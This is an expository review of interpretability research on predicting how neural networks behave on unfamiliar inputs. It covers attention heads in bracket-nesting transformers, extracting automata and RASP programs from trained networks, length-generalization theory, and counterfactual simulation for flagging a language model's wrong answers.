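The 18 networks in the second row give nearly identical answers, and their nesting accuracy is about 55% because of how the test strings were made. Among strings with ten opening and ten closing brackets, half start with a closing bracket and one in eleven is properly nested. Properly nested strings all start with an opening bracket, so after removing them, $0.5 / (10/11) = 55\%$ of the remaining strings start with a closing bracket.

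These networks cannot be using the same rule on training strings, because it would wrongly accept about half of those with unequal counts. Li and colleagues think the check on the first bracket is a leftover circuit that the network relies on early in training and later learns to suppress on training strings, but not on others. Their evidence is that 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay end up in this group, and none of the 60 trained with it do. Most one-layer networks also seem to pass through 55% nesting accuracy during training. However, the researchers could check individual answers at only five saved points, and deeper networks sometimes pass through 55% without following the first bracket.

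A single rule would also explain these results without any suppression. Suppose a network accepts a string if the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one. This rule gives the right answer on every training string. The check on the first bracket is redundant there, because training strings with equal counts are all nested and so start with an opening bracket. The test strings all have equal counts, so the first bracket alone determines the network's answer on them.

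On either account, the check on the first bracket has no detectable effect on training strings, like the ReLU unit that switches on only at 10. Revealing that unit took an input far outside the training range, but the string `)(` is enough to reveal the check.

### Heads that mark nesting violations

To predict which rule a network follows, Li and colleagues measured how much attention each head gives each bracket from the marker after the last bracket, where the network gives its answer. They call a position a violation if the depth there is below zero. A head tracks violations on a string if it gives every violation more attention than every non-violation, or if it gives every violation less. They call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

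Training strings are enough to find heads that separate nesting violations from other brackets, because many training strings with unequal counts contain violations. In `()))`, for example, the depths after each bracket are 1, 0, −1 and −2. The equal-count rule depends only on the final depth, while the nesting rule depends on whether the depth was ever negative. Such a head therefore suggests that the network represents nesting, even though the training task does not require it.

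Most hierarchical heads are either violation-detecting or sign-matching. A violation-detecting head always gives more attention to violations than to other brackets. A sign-matching head does so only if the string ends below depth zero, as `()))` does. On `())(((`, which ends at depth 2, it gives more attention to the other brackets. Among the networks with hierarchical heads, 81% have only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type, and 8% both.

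None of the one-layer networks has a hierarchical head or follows the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the test strings, but only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head. The others may not need one, since a head that attends equally to every bracket can compute the depth, as in the hand-designed bracket transformer.

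The researchers also tested how well the heads predict the behaviour of networks held back from the analysis. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting network, so 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Held-out networks, familiar settings | Held-out networks, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
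| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other networks with the same settings were available for comparison, a network's settings predicted its behaviour outside the training distribution better than its heads did. This comparison includes the one-layer networks, which are easy to classify by either method. When the combination of depth and weight decay was new, the settings were almost useless for prediction, but the heads still helped.

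The statistics in the middle row, such as the largest attention weight and the average position of the attention, make no reference to nesting, yet they predicted slightly better than the heads. However, they require a set of networks whose behaviour on the test strings is already known, so that a learning algorithm can find which values go with nesting. Treating a head that marks violations as a sign of the nesting rule gives a prediction without such examples.

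### The same approach with English questions

A revised version of the study adds 79 larger transformers, with about 19 million parameters each, that turn English statements into questions. From "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a network should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are always the same word in the training data, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

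All 79 networks are perfectly accurate on the training distribution and differ essentially only in their random starting weights and data order. Li and colleagues looked in the first three of the six layers for a head that reliably attends to the main auxiliary just before the network writes the question, and found such a head in 59 of the 79. Of those 59 networks, 76% usually moved the main auxiliary in the new sentences, and 85% of the networks that usually moved it had the head.

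These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because most of the networks moved the main auxiliary anyway. They imply that about 45 of the 59 networks with the head did so, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. The head is informative, but guessing "main auxiliary" for every network would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

### Removing the heads that predict nesting

To test whether hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues replaced the attention of every head in the bracket networks with equal attention to all earlier tokens. They then grouped the networks by what their heads do on the test strings. Accuracy at nesting fell in networks with violation-detecting heads, as it should if those heads carry out the rule, but rose in networks with sign-matching heads. Sign-matching heads interfere with the nesting rule, even though they predict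 it about as well as violation-detecting heads do.

Replacing all the attention at once could have removed some other head that accompanies the sign-matching ones, but changing one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects. So did using each head's average attention instead of equal attention. Weight decay makes sign-matching heads more common, so, unlike the check on the first bracket, they are probably not leftovers. Li and colleagues suggest the heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

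Someone with only the training strings would not have found this interference. When the researchers grouped heads by what they do on training strings, removing either type tended to lower nesting accuracy. One likely reason is that heads can change roles between training and test strings. Every test string ends at depth zero, so a sign-matching head should favour the brackets that are not violations, but a quarter of the heads that match signs on training strings favour the violations instead. The description "favours violations only when the string ends below zero" is accurate for these heads on training strings but wrong on test strings. Lee and colleagues mention a similar failure in a language model, where a refusal feature found in chat transcripts did not carry over to ordinary web text.

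Equal attention had large effects on the test strings but lowered accuracy on the training distribution by only about half a percentage point on average. The two effects were weakly correlated across the networks (0.24). An ablation study on strings from the training distribution would therefore have suggested that these attention patterns hardly matter, and would have given little indication of which networks depend on them elsewhere.

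Li and colleagues suspect that the networks contain backup circuits that can make up for the loss on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. The task may also be part of the explanation, since comparing the two counts is enough on the training distribution and equal attention is well suited to counting. Either way, Li and colleagues are right to treat the lack of an effect on familiar inputs as weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

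In the question-forming networks, however, disabling the predictive heads changed average accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect. The heads predict the rule there without seeming to help or hinder it. Li and colleagues therefore present the sign-matching heads as proof that a pattern can both predict a rule and suppress it, and do not say how often this happens.

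### Whether a predictor has to be a cause

Li and colleagues conclude that an interpretation can be useful without being causally faithful. They compare their approach to twin studies in genetics, which can be more informative than editing a single gene, because an edit may disrupt unrelated processes. In their view, an algorithm leaves traces in a network's activations, and these traces can reveal the algorithm even if the network does not use them. They link this to instrumentalism, the view in philosophy of science that theories are meant to predict observations and that their concepts need not correspond to real objects.

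Naomi Saphra, one of the study's researchers, defends the approach in Quanta Magazine's interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). Switching off a neuron may ruin a model's French simply because the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the model. Saphra thinks a structure and a behaviour are probably linked if they occur together across many random starts with everything else held constant, and that this supports a much stronger claim than studying one finished model does.

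Joshi and colleagues disagree. They class correlations as the weakest of three kinds of evidence, below interventions and counterfactuals, and argue that no amount of weaker evidence establishes a stronger kind of claim. They also reject the more pragmatic position that good results on a well-chosen test are enough. They argue that such results carry over only if they rule out other internal explanations that would pass the test but fail in the case of interest. For example, the way these networks learn could cause both hierarchical heads and nesting behaviour, and a different training method might produce one without the other.

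This objection does not undermine the prediction for networks trained in the same way, because a common cause is enough to make an indicator reliable. It matters for other networks, because the correlation comes from a particular population, and a new network may differ from that population as much as an unfamiliar input differs from the training data. The scores for unfamiliar settings are only a weak test of this, since all the networks learned the same task and share the same basic design.

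*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists the bracket study among results that "confirmed a link between the mechanism and its associated behavior". But for the sign-matching heads, the link is a correlation, and the causal effect is in the opposite direction.

Comparable models are also hard to find. Training 270 tiny transformers takes little compute, but according to Saphra, quoted in Quanta Magazine, developers of large models rarely share intermediate versions from training, and access to more than one training run is even rarer.

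Somewhat larger networks have been studied in this way. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 image classifiers by how well they would handle an unfamiliar style of picture. The main dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and each classifier trains on three of these styles. The researchers extract a circuit for every class in every training style and compute

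$$\text{score} = \text{average similarity within a class} - \text{average similarity between classes},$$

where both averages compare circuits from different styles. A high score means that the network recognises dogs in much the same way in paintings and photographs, and in a different way from horses. The ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on the style left out. Accuracy on held-out images in the familiar styles gave 0.73.

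Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking becomes correct as the number of sampled styles grows. The proof assumes that a classifier with higher average accuracy over all styles always has a higher average score. They support this assumption with experiments, but prove only that perfect accuracy requires consistent and distinct circuits. The theorem treats the styles as random draws from a fixed distribution, and most of the experiments use only three styles.

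Their 48 classifiers cover each combination of four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation once, with no repeats from different random starts. The results therefore can't show whether knowing the circuits adds anything to knowing how a classifier was trained. The correlation stays at about 0.9 or higher within one architecture or one training method, but the classifiers being compared still differ in training recipe. For the bracket networks, the recipe alone was the best predictor except when the researchers held out whole settings.

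Language models doing arithmetic provide similar evidence. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that models tend to generalise between two ways of writing a problem when the same components are active for both. The relationship holds across formats, models and individual problems, so it does not depend entirely on having many models. But the model's uncertainty about its answer, measured from the output probabilities, predicts correctness at least as well. The paper also offers no theory of when the relationship should hold.

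### What training history adds

If a population of networks is unavailable, versions of a single network saved during training are another source of evidence. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra compares some structures in trained networks to the human tailbone, which has lost its original function. An observer who sees only the final network may invent a purpose for such a structure. Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on several saved versions.

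Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to just one class, such as cats. Preventing these neurons from forming during training improves the network's performance, even though they may seem necessary for recognising that class. Biderman and colleagues report that later work explained this by showing that the neurons are a remnant of early training.

A model's training history can also support a claim that a structure matters. In one kind of language model, an attention pattern that follows grammatical structure appeared suddenly, and the model got better at difficult grammar soon afterwards. That order alone could be a coincidence, but Biderman and colleagues describe how researchers then intervened to change when the pattern appeared and confirmed that it caused the improvement. The Gradient essay also states that causal claims need interventions.

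Saved versions of the bracket networks show that a network's rule can change after its training accuracy has stopped improving. Networks that settle on the nesting rule often do so long after they become almost perfect on the training distribution. A description of how an earlier version handles unfamiliar strings may therefore be wrong for the final version, even though both give the same answers in training.

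A record of training also cannot show which mechanisms from earlier in training remain in the finished network. Most one-layer networks seem to go through a phase of checking the first bracket, and those trained with weight decay all lose this check by the end. If the record shows that phase, it is worth testing the finished network on a few strings that start with a closing bracket and have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

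## Programs extracted from transformers, tested on longer inputs

The test strings for the bracket classifiers were no longer than the training strings. Longer strings have probability zero under such a training distribution, so agreement on short strings doesn't guarantee agreement on longer ones. A circuit often doesn't apply to longer strings at all, because it specifies which connections matter at particular positions in one template. A program can refer to "the previous token" or "the most frequent token", which make sense at any length. An extracted program therefore gives a prediction for every longer input, and running the network on some of those inputs tests the predictions.

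### Automata from recurrent networks

Since the 1990s, researchers have extracted descriptions of this kind from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, as ARC's ten-weight network does. The usual description is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states. Each symbol moves the automaton to its next state, and the last state determines whether it accepts the string. An automaton with two states can check whether a string of any length contains an even number of 1s.

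*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether the network accepts a given string, which can be answered by running the network. The second is whether the current automaton matches the network and, if not, on which string it fails. This has no exact answer in practice, because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav therefore compared the L* automaton with a second one, which they built by dividing the network's possible activations into regions and treating each region as a state. When the two automata classify a string differently, running the network on it shows which one is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string serves as a counterexample for L*. If the second automaton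 is wrong, its regions need a finer division. The process stops when the two automata are equivalent, which does not prove that either matches the network.

Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from nine networks trained on randomly generated languages. They had selected these networks for accuracy on strings of up to 28 symbols, and their method always returns the shortest counterexample available, so the automata were probably based mostly on short strings. The automata still agreed with the networks on about 99.9% of random strings of 1,000 symbols, although random samples can miss rare failures.

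Other networks had similar failures. One had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction found that the network accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such string in 400 seconds. The extraction suggested strings worth testing even though it never produced a good description of this network. Its last automaton had 134 states and was close to chance on the training strings.

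The form of a description can also limit which inputs it holds for. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from two networks that recognise balanced brackets. The automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings but tracked nesting only to depth 8, although the training strings were nested up to depth 11. A finite automaton cannot count without limit, so at some depth it must disagree with any network that does.

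### From transformer to program

The same three researchers later designed RASP, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. A "select" instruction determines how much each position attends to each earlier one, and "aggregate" combines information from them. Element-wise instructions process each position separately, as the small networks between attention steps do. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into a working transformer.

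Recovering a program from a compiled transformer is much easier than recovering one from a trained network. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to decompile transformers into their original programs. It reproduced over 30% of the programs exactly, and over 70% of its outputs computed the right function. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that compiled transformers contain only the components their programs need. Ordinary training doesn't produce networks with so little extra structure.

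Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small transformers trained in the normal way. Their dialect, D-RASP (for "decompiled RASP"), uses the same softmax averages as a transformer, which makes an exact translation possible. Let $t_i$ be a list with a 1 for the token at position $i$ and 0 for every other token, and let $p_i$ record the position in the same way. The network turns these into activations $Et_i + Pp_i$, where $E$ and $P$ are learned matrices. In the first layer, a head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is then

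$$(Et_i + Pp_i)^\top M\,(Et_j + Pp_j) = t_i^\top E^\top M E\, t_j + t_i^\top E^\top M P\, p_j + p_i^\top P^\top M E\, t_j + p_i^\top P^\top M P\, p_j,$$

where $M$ combines the head's query and key weights. Each of the four terms becomes one line of the program. The rows and columns of its matrix, such as $E^\top M E$, stand for tokens or positions, so a person can read it.

Layer normalization is hard to translate into a program because the standard deviation it divides by changes with the input. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues assume that a constant can replace this divisor with almost no effect on the output. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the program computes the same function as the network on every input. But the program, like the weights themselves, is too long to be useful. Each path through the network needs its own lines, so a network with one layer and one head gives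 13 lines, while one with four layers of four heads gives 16,201,616.

The researchers therefore prune the program next, using an optimisation procedure that replaces as many connections as it can with constants while keeping the output close to the network's. They then try to swap the remaining matrices and element-wise operations for simple ones, such as "attend to the same token" or "attend to the previous position". They count an extraction as successful if the program and the network agree on every prediction in the answer for at least 90% of random inputs.

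### Two extracted programs

One task is to find the most frequent letter in a string. Pruning reduced both a one-layer and a four-layer network for this task to a three-line program. Given a start marker, the letters `a b b` and a separator, the program works as follows.

1. It averages all the tokens so far with equal weight. At the separator, the shares are 2/5 for `b` and 1/5 each for `a`, the start marker and the separator.
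2. It uses the shares of the letters as scores and ignores those of the two markers, so `b` scores twice as much as `a`.
3. It converts the scores into probabilities, and `b` wins.

This procedure gives the right answer at any length, provided there is no tie. The one-layer network was always right on strings of up to 50 letters, but its accuracy fell to 99.7% at lengths 51 to 100 and 98.4% at lengths 101 to 150. The final program's accuracy rounds to 100%, so it predicts few if any of the network's mistakes and does not show that they become more common as strings get longer. The mistakes may occur because a lead of one letter in a string of 150 changes the shares by less than 1%. A slight unevenness in the network's attention, which the program leaves out, could then reverse the result.

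The program for copying a list without repeated tokens first stores at each position the token before it. For the list 7, 3, 9, this gives:

| Token | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored token | start marker | 7 | 3 | 9 |

After writing 7, the program looks for a position that has stored a 7. It finds the 3 and writes it, then finds the 9 the same way. Special rules handle the first token and the end. This is how an induction head works, and the extraction method found it automatically.

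The program also implies a prediction about lists that never occurred in training. In 7, 3, 7, 9, the positions of 3 and 9 both store a 7. The program averages them, so it cannot determine which should come first.

### Which networks yielded programs

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The table shows some of the results.

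| Task | Layers, heads | Accuracy, length up to 50 | Accuracy, length 101–150 | Program found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 1, 4 | 100% | 98.4% | Yes |
| Copying without repeats | 2, 1 | 100% | 99.1% | Yes |
| Copying without repeats | 4, 4 | 100% | 0% | No |
| Binary addition | 4, 2 | 50% | 0% | No |
| Repetitions of `abab` | 1, 1 | 100% | 100% | No |

On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalised to longer inputs. Extraction succeeded for the networks that generalised and failed for those that did not, including all the networks for the other three tasks. The researchers also tested 17 simple formal languages, where a network has to list the symbols that may come next. Networks generalised on 14 of these, and extraction succeeded for nine. Extraction failed for the other eight languages. No network generalised on three of them, and on the other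 five the network was at least 90% accurate on long inputs but the layer normalization could not be treated as constant. Failure to extract a program is therefore weak evidence that a network will go wrong on longer inputs. Some of the failures also have little to do with length, since the addition network had not learned its task even on short inputs.

Repeating the training with different random starts produced exceptions in the other direction, where networks yielded programs despite falling short on the longest inputs. In one task, the input interleaves three strings of 0s and 1s, and the network must give the most common digit in each. None of ten networks with the same settings reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs, but two of them yielded programs. This can happen because a program only has to match the network's outputs, including its mistakes, on 90% of inputs of all lengths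 up to 150.

The most readable version of a program can also be less accurate than the threshold suggests. Replacing learned operations with simple ones lowered agreement from 92% to 80% for one published program for the interleaved task, and from 94% to 86% for a program that writes out all the numbers between two given ones.

### Programs found on short inputs only

The extraction used inputs of up to 150 tokens, so an extracted program matches the network on long inputs partly because the procedure kept whatever was needed to match it there. The results are therefore good evidence that networks which generalise often work like short programs, but they don't show that a program found on short inputs predicts what the network does on long ones.

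Huang, Bakalova and colleagues came closer to testing that with six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on inputs of up to 50 tokens. On inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, five were never right and the sixth was right about half the time. They repeated the main pruning step using only the short inputs. For three networks, the simplified version now matched the original on those inputs but not on longer ones, where layer normalization started to matter. For the other three, treating normalization as constant ruined the match even on short inputs.

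A researcher with only the short inputs would have had no reason to doubt the three simplified versions that matched. The experiment does not show how often a match on short inputs fails to hold on longer ones, because all six networks were already known to fail. A fairer test would use short inputs to extract programs from many networks, without knowing which ones generalise, and compare each program's predictions with its network's answers on long inputs.

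The constant that replaces the standard deviation comes from short inputs, and in these three networks it was a poor substitute on long ones. Measuring the standard deviations on a few longer inputs could give some warning of this, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

### What training selects

Even if a program matches a network on all inputs of up to 50 tokens, the parts that pruning removed could still affect the network's output at 51 tokens. A theorem showing that training tends not to produce networks where this happens, similar to the theorems about trained ReLU networks, would be a reason to trust the program on longer inputs.

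Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove a theorem of this kind for an idealised training procedure. For each length $n$, let $U_n$ be the set of transformers that accept inputs of up to $n$ tokens and compute the target function $f$ correctly on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens. The procedure picks a transformer $T_n$ from this set that is almost as simple as possible:

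$$R(T_n) \le \frac{1}{n} + \inf_{T \in U_n} R(T).$$

The complexity $R$ increases with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also penalises attention based purely on position, summed over all distances. This discourages accidental attention between positions so far apart that they never occur together in training.

The theorem requires that one fixed algorithm of a suitable kind computes $f$ at every length. The algorithm may use position only locally, as in "the previous token", or periodically, as in "every third token". If one exists, there is a length $N_0$ such that for every $n > N_0$, $T_n$ is correct on all inputs of up to $n$ tokens, twice the length it was fitted to. The proof relies on there being only finitely many algorithms with a complexity below any given limit. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some finite length, and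 the procedure rejects it once the training inputs are long enough to include that mistake, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

To find out which tasks qualify, Huang, Yang and colleagues use C-RASP, a version of RASP in which programs count positions and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether a string contains `ab` by marking every `b` right after an `a`, counting the marks and testing whether there is at least one. Any task with a C-RASP program that uses position only locally or periodically meets the theorem's condition. A restricted form of D-RASP with rounded values can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

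Copying arbitrary strings does not meet the condition. In a suitable algorithm, a summary of about $C \log N$ bits, where $C$ is a constant, holds all the information about the first $N$ tokens that is needed to process the second half of the input. A summary of that size can take only about $N^C$ values, but there are $2^N$ binary strings of length $N$. For large $N$, two different strings must therefore share a summary, and the algorithm cannot copy both correctly. There is also no C-RASP program that decides whether a string has an even number of 1s, although an automaton with two states can.

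Huang, Yang and colleagues found suitable programs for 13 of the 17 formal languages and proved that none exist for the other four. As predicted, transformers trained on lengths up to 50 generalised to lengths 101 to 150 on the 13 languages and failed on the rest. The researchers chose the training settings partly by accuracy at lengths up to 100, so results on inputs longer than the training ones had some influence on the test.

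Huang, Bakalova and colleagues' later networks also generalised to longer inputs on a language that has no C-RASP program, in which the last symbol other than 2 must be 0. The researchers suspect that their test was too easy. Long runs of 2s after the deciding symbol would make it harder, but these are rare in random strings. The researchers could not extract a program from the network trained on this language, which is consistent with the theory.

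The theorem's assumptions are far from ordinary training. It assumes a perfect fit on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens, whereas real training uses a sample. It also assumes that the procedure nearly minimises a complexity measure that is not part of standard training. Most importantly for a user, the theorem does not specify how large $N_0$ is, so nobody can use it to decide whether training on inputs of up to 50 tokens is enough to rely on a network at 100. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension to vocabularies that grow with the input, but this also relies on an idealised form of learning.

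Networks trained on the same task with the same settings did not all generalise to longer inputs. Copying without repeats meets the theorem's condition, but only seven of ten networks generalised. When the task was to write out the numbers between two given numbers, only one of ten did, although a short program for the task exists and was extracted from that network.

### Pretrained language models

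Whole language models probably cannot be reduced to short programs, because they learn from such varied text. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think some parts, such as induction heads, might be. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether the theory's predictions still hold after pretraining on large amounts of text, using copying tasks and retrieval tasks, such as finding the token that comes after the first or last occurrence of a given one.

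In the experiment closest to the theory, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on lengths 101 to 200. The results matched the theory's predictions on all ten tasks. The model stayed perfectly accurate on the six tasks that have C-RASP programs with suitable use of position, and did worse on the four that do not. On longer inputs, for example, it could find what follows the first occurrence of a token, but could not reliably find what follows the last. They counted only runs that fitted the training data almost perfectly, which is also what the theorem assumes.

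Veitsman and colleagues had earlier prompted Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models to do the same tasks on strings of up to 50 tokens, without further training, and the results were less clear. The models copied strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly, although the theory gives no guarantee for this task. They often failed to find the token after the first occurrence of a given token, a task for which the theory does give a guarantee. They were also better at retrieving the token to the right of a given one than the token to its left, although the theory treats the two directions alike. Fine-tuning GPT-2 largely removed this difference. The theory concerns what a transformer can learn to do at all lengths, and a pretrained model may not have learned it or may not do it when prompted. Strings of 50 tokens are also well within the lengths these models saw in training, so the prompting experiment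 hardly tests length generalization.

On longer texts, the models had the weakness that the copying program implies. Veitsman and colleagues asked them to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of random pseudo-Latin. The first error almost always came just after a token that had different continuations elsewhere in the paragraph, like the 7 in 7, 3, 7, 9. This is weaker evidence if most tokens in such text are ambiguous anyway, as they may well be when the words come from a small vocabulary. Ambiguity alone was not enough to cause errors, since the models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, perhaps because the meaning helped determine the next token. Someone who knows the mechanism could identify the ambiguous tokens in advance, but Veitsman and colleagues found no pattern in which ones led to mistakes.

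## Checking a language model's known mechanism on each new input

Knowing how a language model copies text makes it possible to identify tokens it might copy wrongly, but nobody can yet predict which of those it will get wrong. It may be easier to run the model on each input and check whether the known mechanism was active. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether such a check can identify a model's wrong answers on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

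### Locating an algorithm inside a language model

One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies within a given range. A simple algorithm for this compares the price with each end of the range and answers yes if it passes both comparisons. The algorithm is a small causal model, meaning a set of variables with rules for how some determine others. A neural network is a very large causal model, with activations as its variables. Causal abstraction is the attempt to show that the small model is a simplified version of the large one. For this to be true, each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network's activations, and changing the variable must have the same effect on the answer as changing that part.

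Researchers test this with interchange interventions. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compares them to debugging a program. The programmer runs it on two inputs, pauses both runs at the same point, copies one variable's value from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue.

| Prompt | Above the lower limit? | Below the upper limit? | Answer |
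|---|---|---|---|
| A: price 7, range 5 to 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: price 12, range 5 to 10 | Yes | No | No |
| A, with B's value for the upper limit | Yes | No | No |

If copying certain activations from B into A changes the network's answer from yes to no, those activations probably carry the result of the upper comparison. Copying the result of the lower comparison should change nothing, because it is the same in both prompts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

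A variable is usually spread over many activations, so the researchers have to search for it. Their method learns a few perpendicular directions, the rows of a matrix $Q$, and replaces the activations $r_A$ with

$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_A + Q^\top Q\, r_B.$$

Each swap takes B's values along the learned directions and keeps A's values everywhere else. Gradient descent adjusts $Q$ to make as many swaps as possible succeed. Huang, Tao and colleagues fitted $Q$ on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly.

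Limiting the search to directions is important. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any function can be used to translate between activations and variables, then under reasonable assumptions every network can be matched to every algorithm. Even a search limited to directions can seem to succeed when there is nothing to find. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of the method to a model with random weights, which could not do the price task, and reached accuracies of up to 69%, about as high as always giving the most common answer would. Accuracy fell to zero on altered prompts, so new inputs were a good test of whether the structure was real.

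### Two ways to predict a mistake

Huang, Tao and colleagues call their main method counterfactual simulation. Another of their tasks names two people, repeats one of the names, and asks for the name that occurs only once. The network solves it partly by working out whether that name came first or second. Suppose that a new prompt contains two Chinese names and the model answers with the first. The researchers copy the position variable from this prompt into $k$ familiar prompts, which the model is known to answer correctly. If the variable clearly holds "first", the model should now give the first name in each of them, even where the second was right. The score is the share of familiar prompts where this happens:

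$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{output after swap } i = \text{output the algorithm expects}\big].$$

A low score suggests that the new answer did not come from the usual mechanism and is more likely to be wrong. The method doesn't require examples of wrong answers, and it can use the model's own answer to the new prompt as the expected output, but it requires running the model $k$ more times.

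Value probing takes less computation. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value from the same directions, and use the classifier's confidence on the new prompt as the prediction. They expected confidence to be low when an activation lies between those for two values or outside the range of familiar activations. The expectation is doubtful in the second case, because a linear classifier with softmax usually becomes more confident far from its training data, as ReLU classifiers do.

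### Results on five tasks

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the price and name tasks and three others: naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. For each task, they changed the prompts in two ways that should not affect how to solve it, such as adding typos or rewording the question. The changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

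They compared their methods with two older kinds of predictor, confidence scores and correctness probes. A confidence score is the probability the model gives to its answer. A correctness probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of right and wrong answers, usually at the last token of the prompt. The table shows the AUC-ROC of each method for seven of the ten changes. This is the ranking score used for the bracket classifiers, and here it is the probability of ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one. For each change, the confidence column gives the best result from four versions of the score, which favours that method.

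| Task and change | Confidence score | Correctness probe, last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Name that occurs once, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Country of a city, Japanese labels | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Country of a city, both examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, added option "The correct answer is A" | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
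| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods. The average gain is only about 0.08 over the best older predictor in each row of the table, but a user could not know in advance which predictor that would be. Value probing was less reliable, scoring from 0.61 to 0.87 across the ten changes.

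Scores on familiar prompts were a poor guide to which method would work better on unfamiliar ones. On the original price task, the correctness probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907, but counterfactual simulation scored higher with the new currency. Huang, Tao and colleagues attribute its robustness mainly to using activations that cause the answer. The swapping itself also seems to matter, because a correctness probe trained on the causal variable still fell from 0.955 to 0.693 when the currency changed, nearly as much as the probe at the last token.

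The advantage of counterfactual simulation also grew as the task got harder. In one altered version of the country task, the prompt gives two example cities from the same country before the question. The model was 89% accurate with example cities from Vietnam and 72% accurate with cities from Suriname. Over the same range, one version of the confidence score fell from 0.903 to 0.693, while counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.91 and 0.95.

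These prompts may not be outside the model's training distribution, since Llama has almost certainly seen other currencies and typing errors in training. The researchers define a shift relative to the task's mechanism, partly because developers often keep training data private. The experiments do show that directions found on one set of prompts remained useful on another.

The algorithm makes two comparisons and combines them correctly in every currency, so anyone who treated it as a complete description of the model would have expected no mistakes. The researchers used it to decide which activations to examine and to work out what should happen when they moved them. The resulting prediction can be made only after the model has processed the new prompt, and it applies only to that prompt.

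### Firm mistakes

Counterfactual simulation seems to measure how stable a value inside the network is. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) supports this reading with a related test, which measures how large an internal change a model's answer can withstand. On every model and dataset tested, right answers withstood larger changes on average than wrong ones.

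The check can also miss errors that come from false facts the model has learned. For the exam questions, the researchers located only one variable, the position of the chosen option. If the model has learned a false fact about international law, it may represent the wrong option's position as strongly as it would the right one's, and the check would not flag the error. This may be why the gain on exam questions was small. On the original exam prompts, the ordinary confidence score did slightly better than the check, at 0.810 against 0.785.

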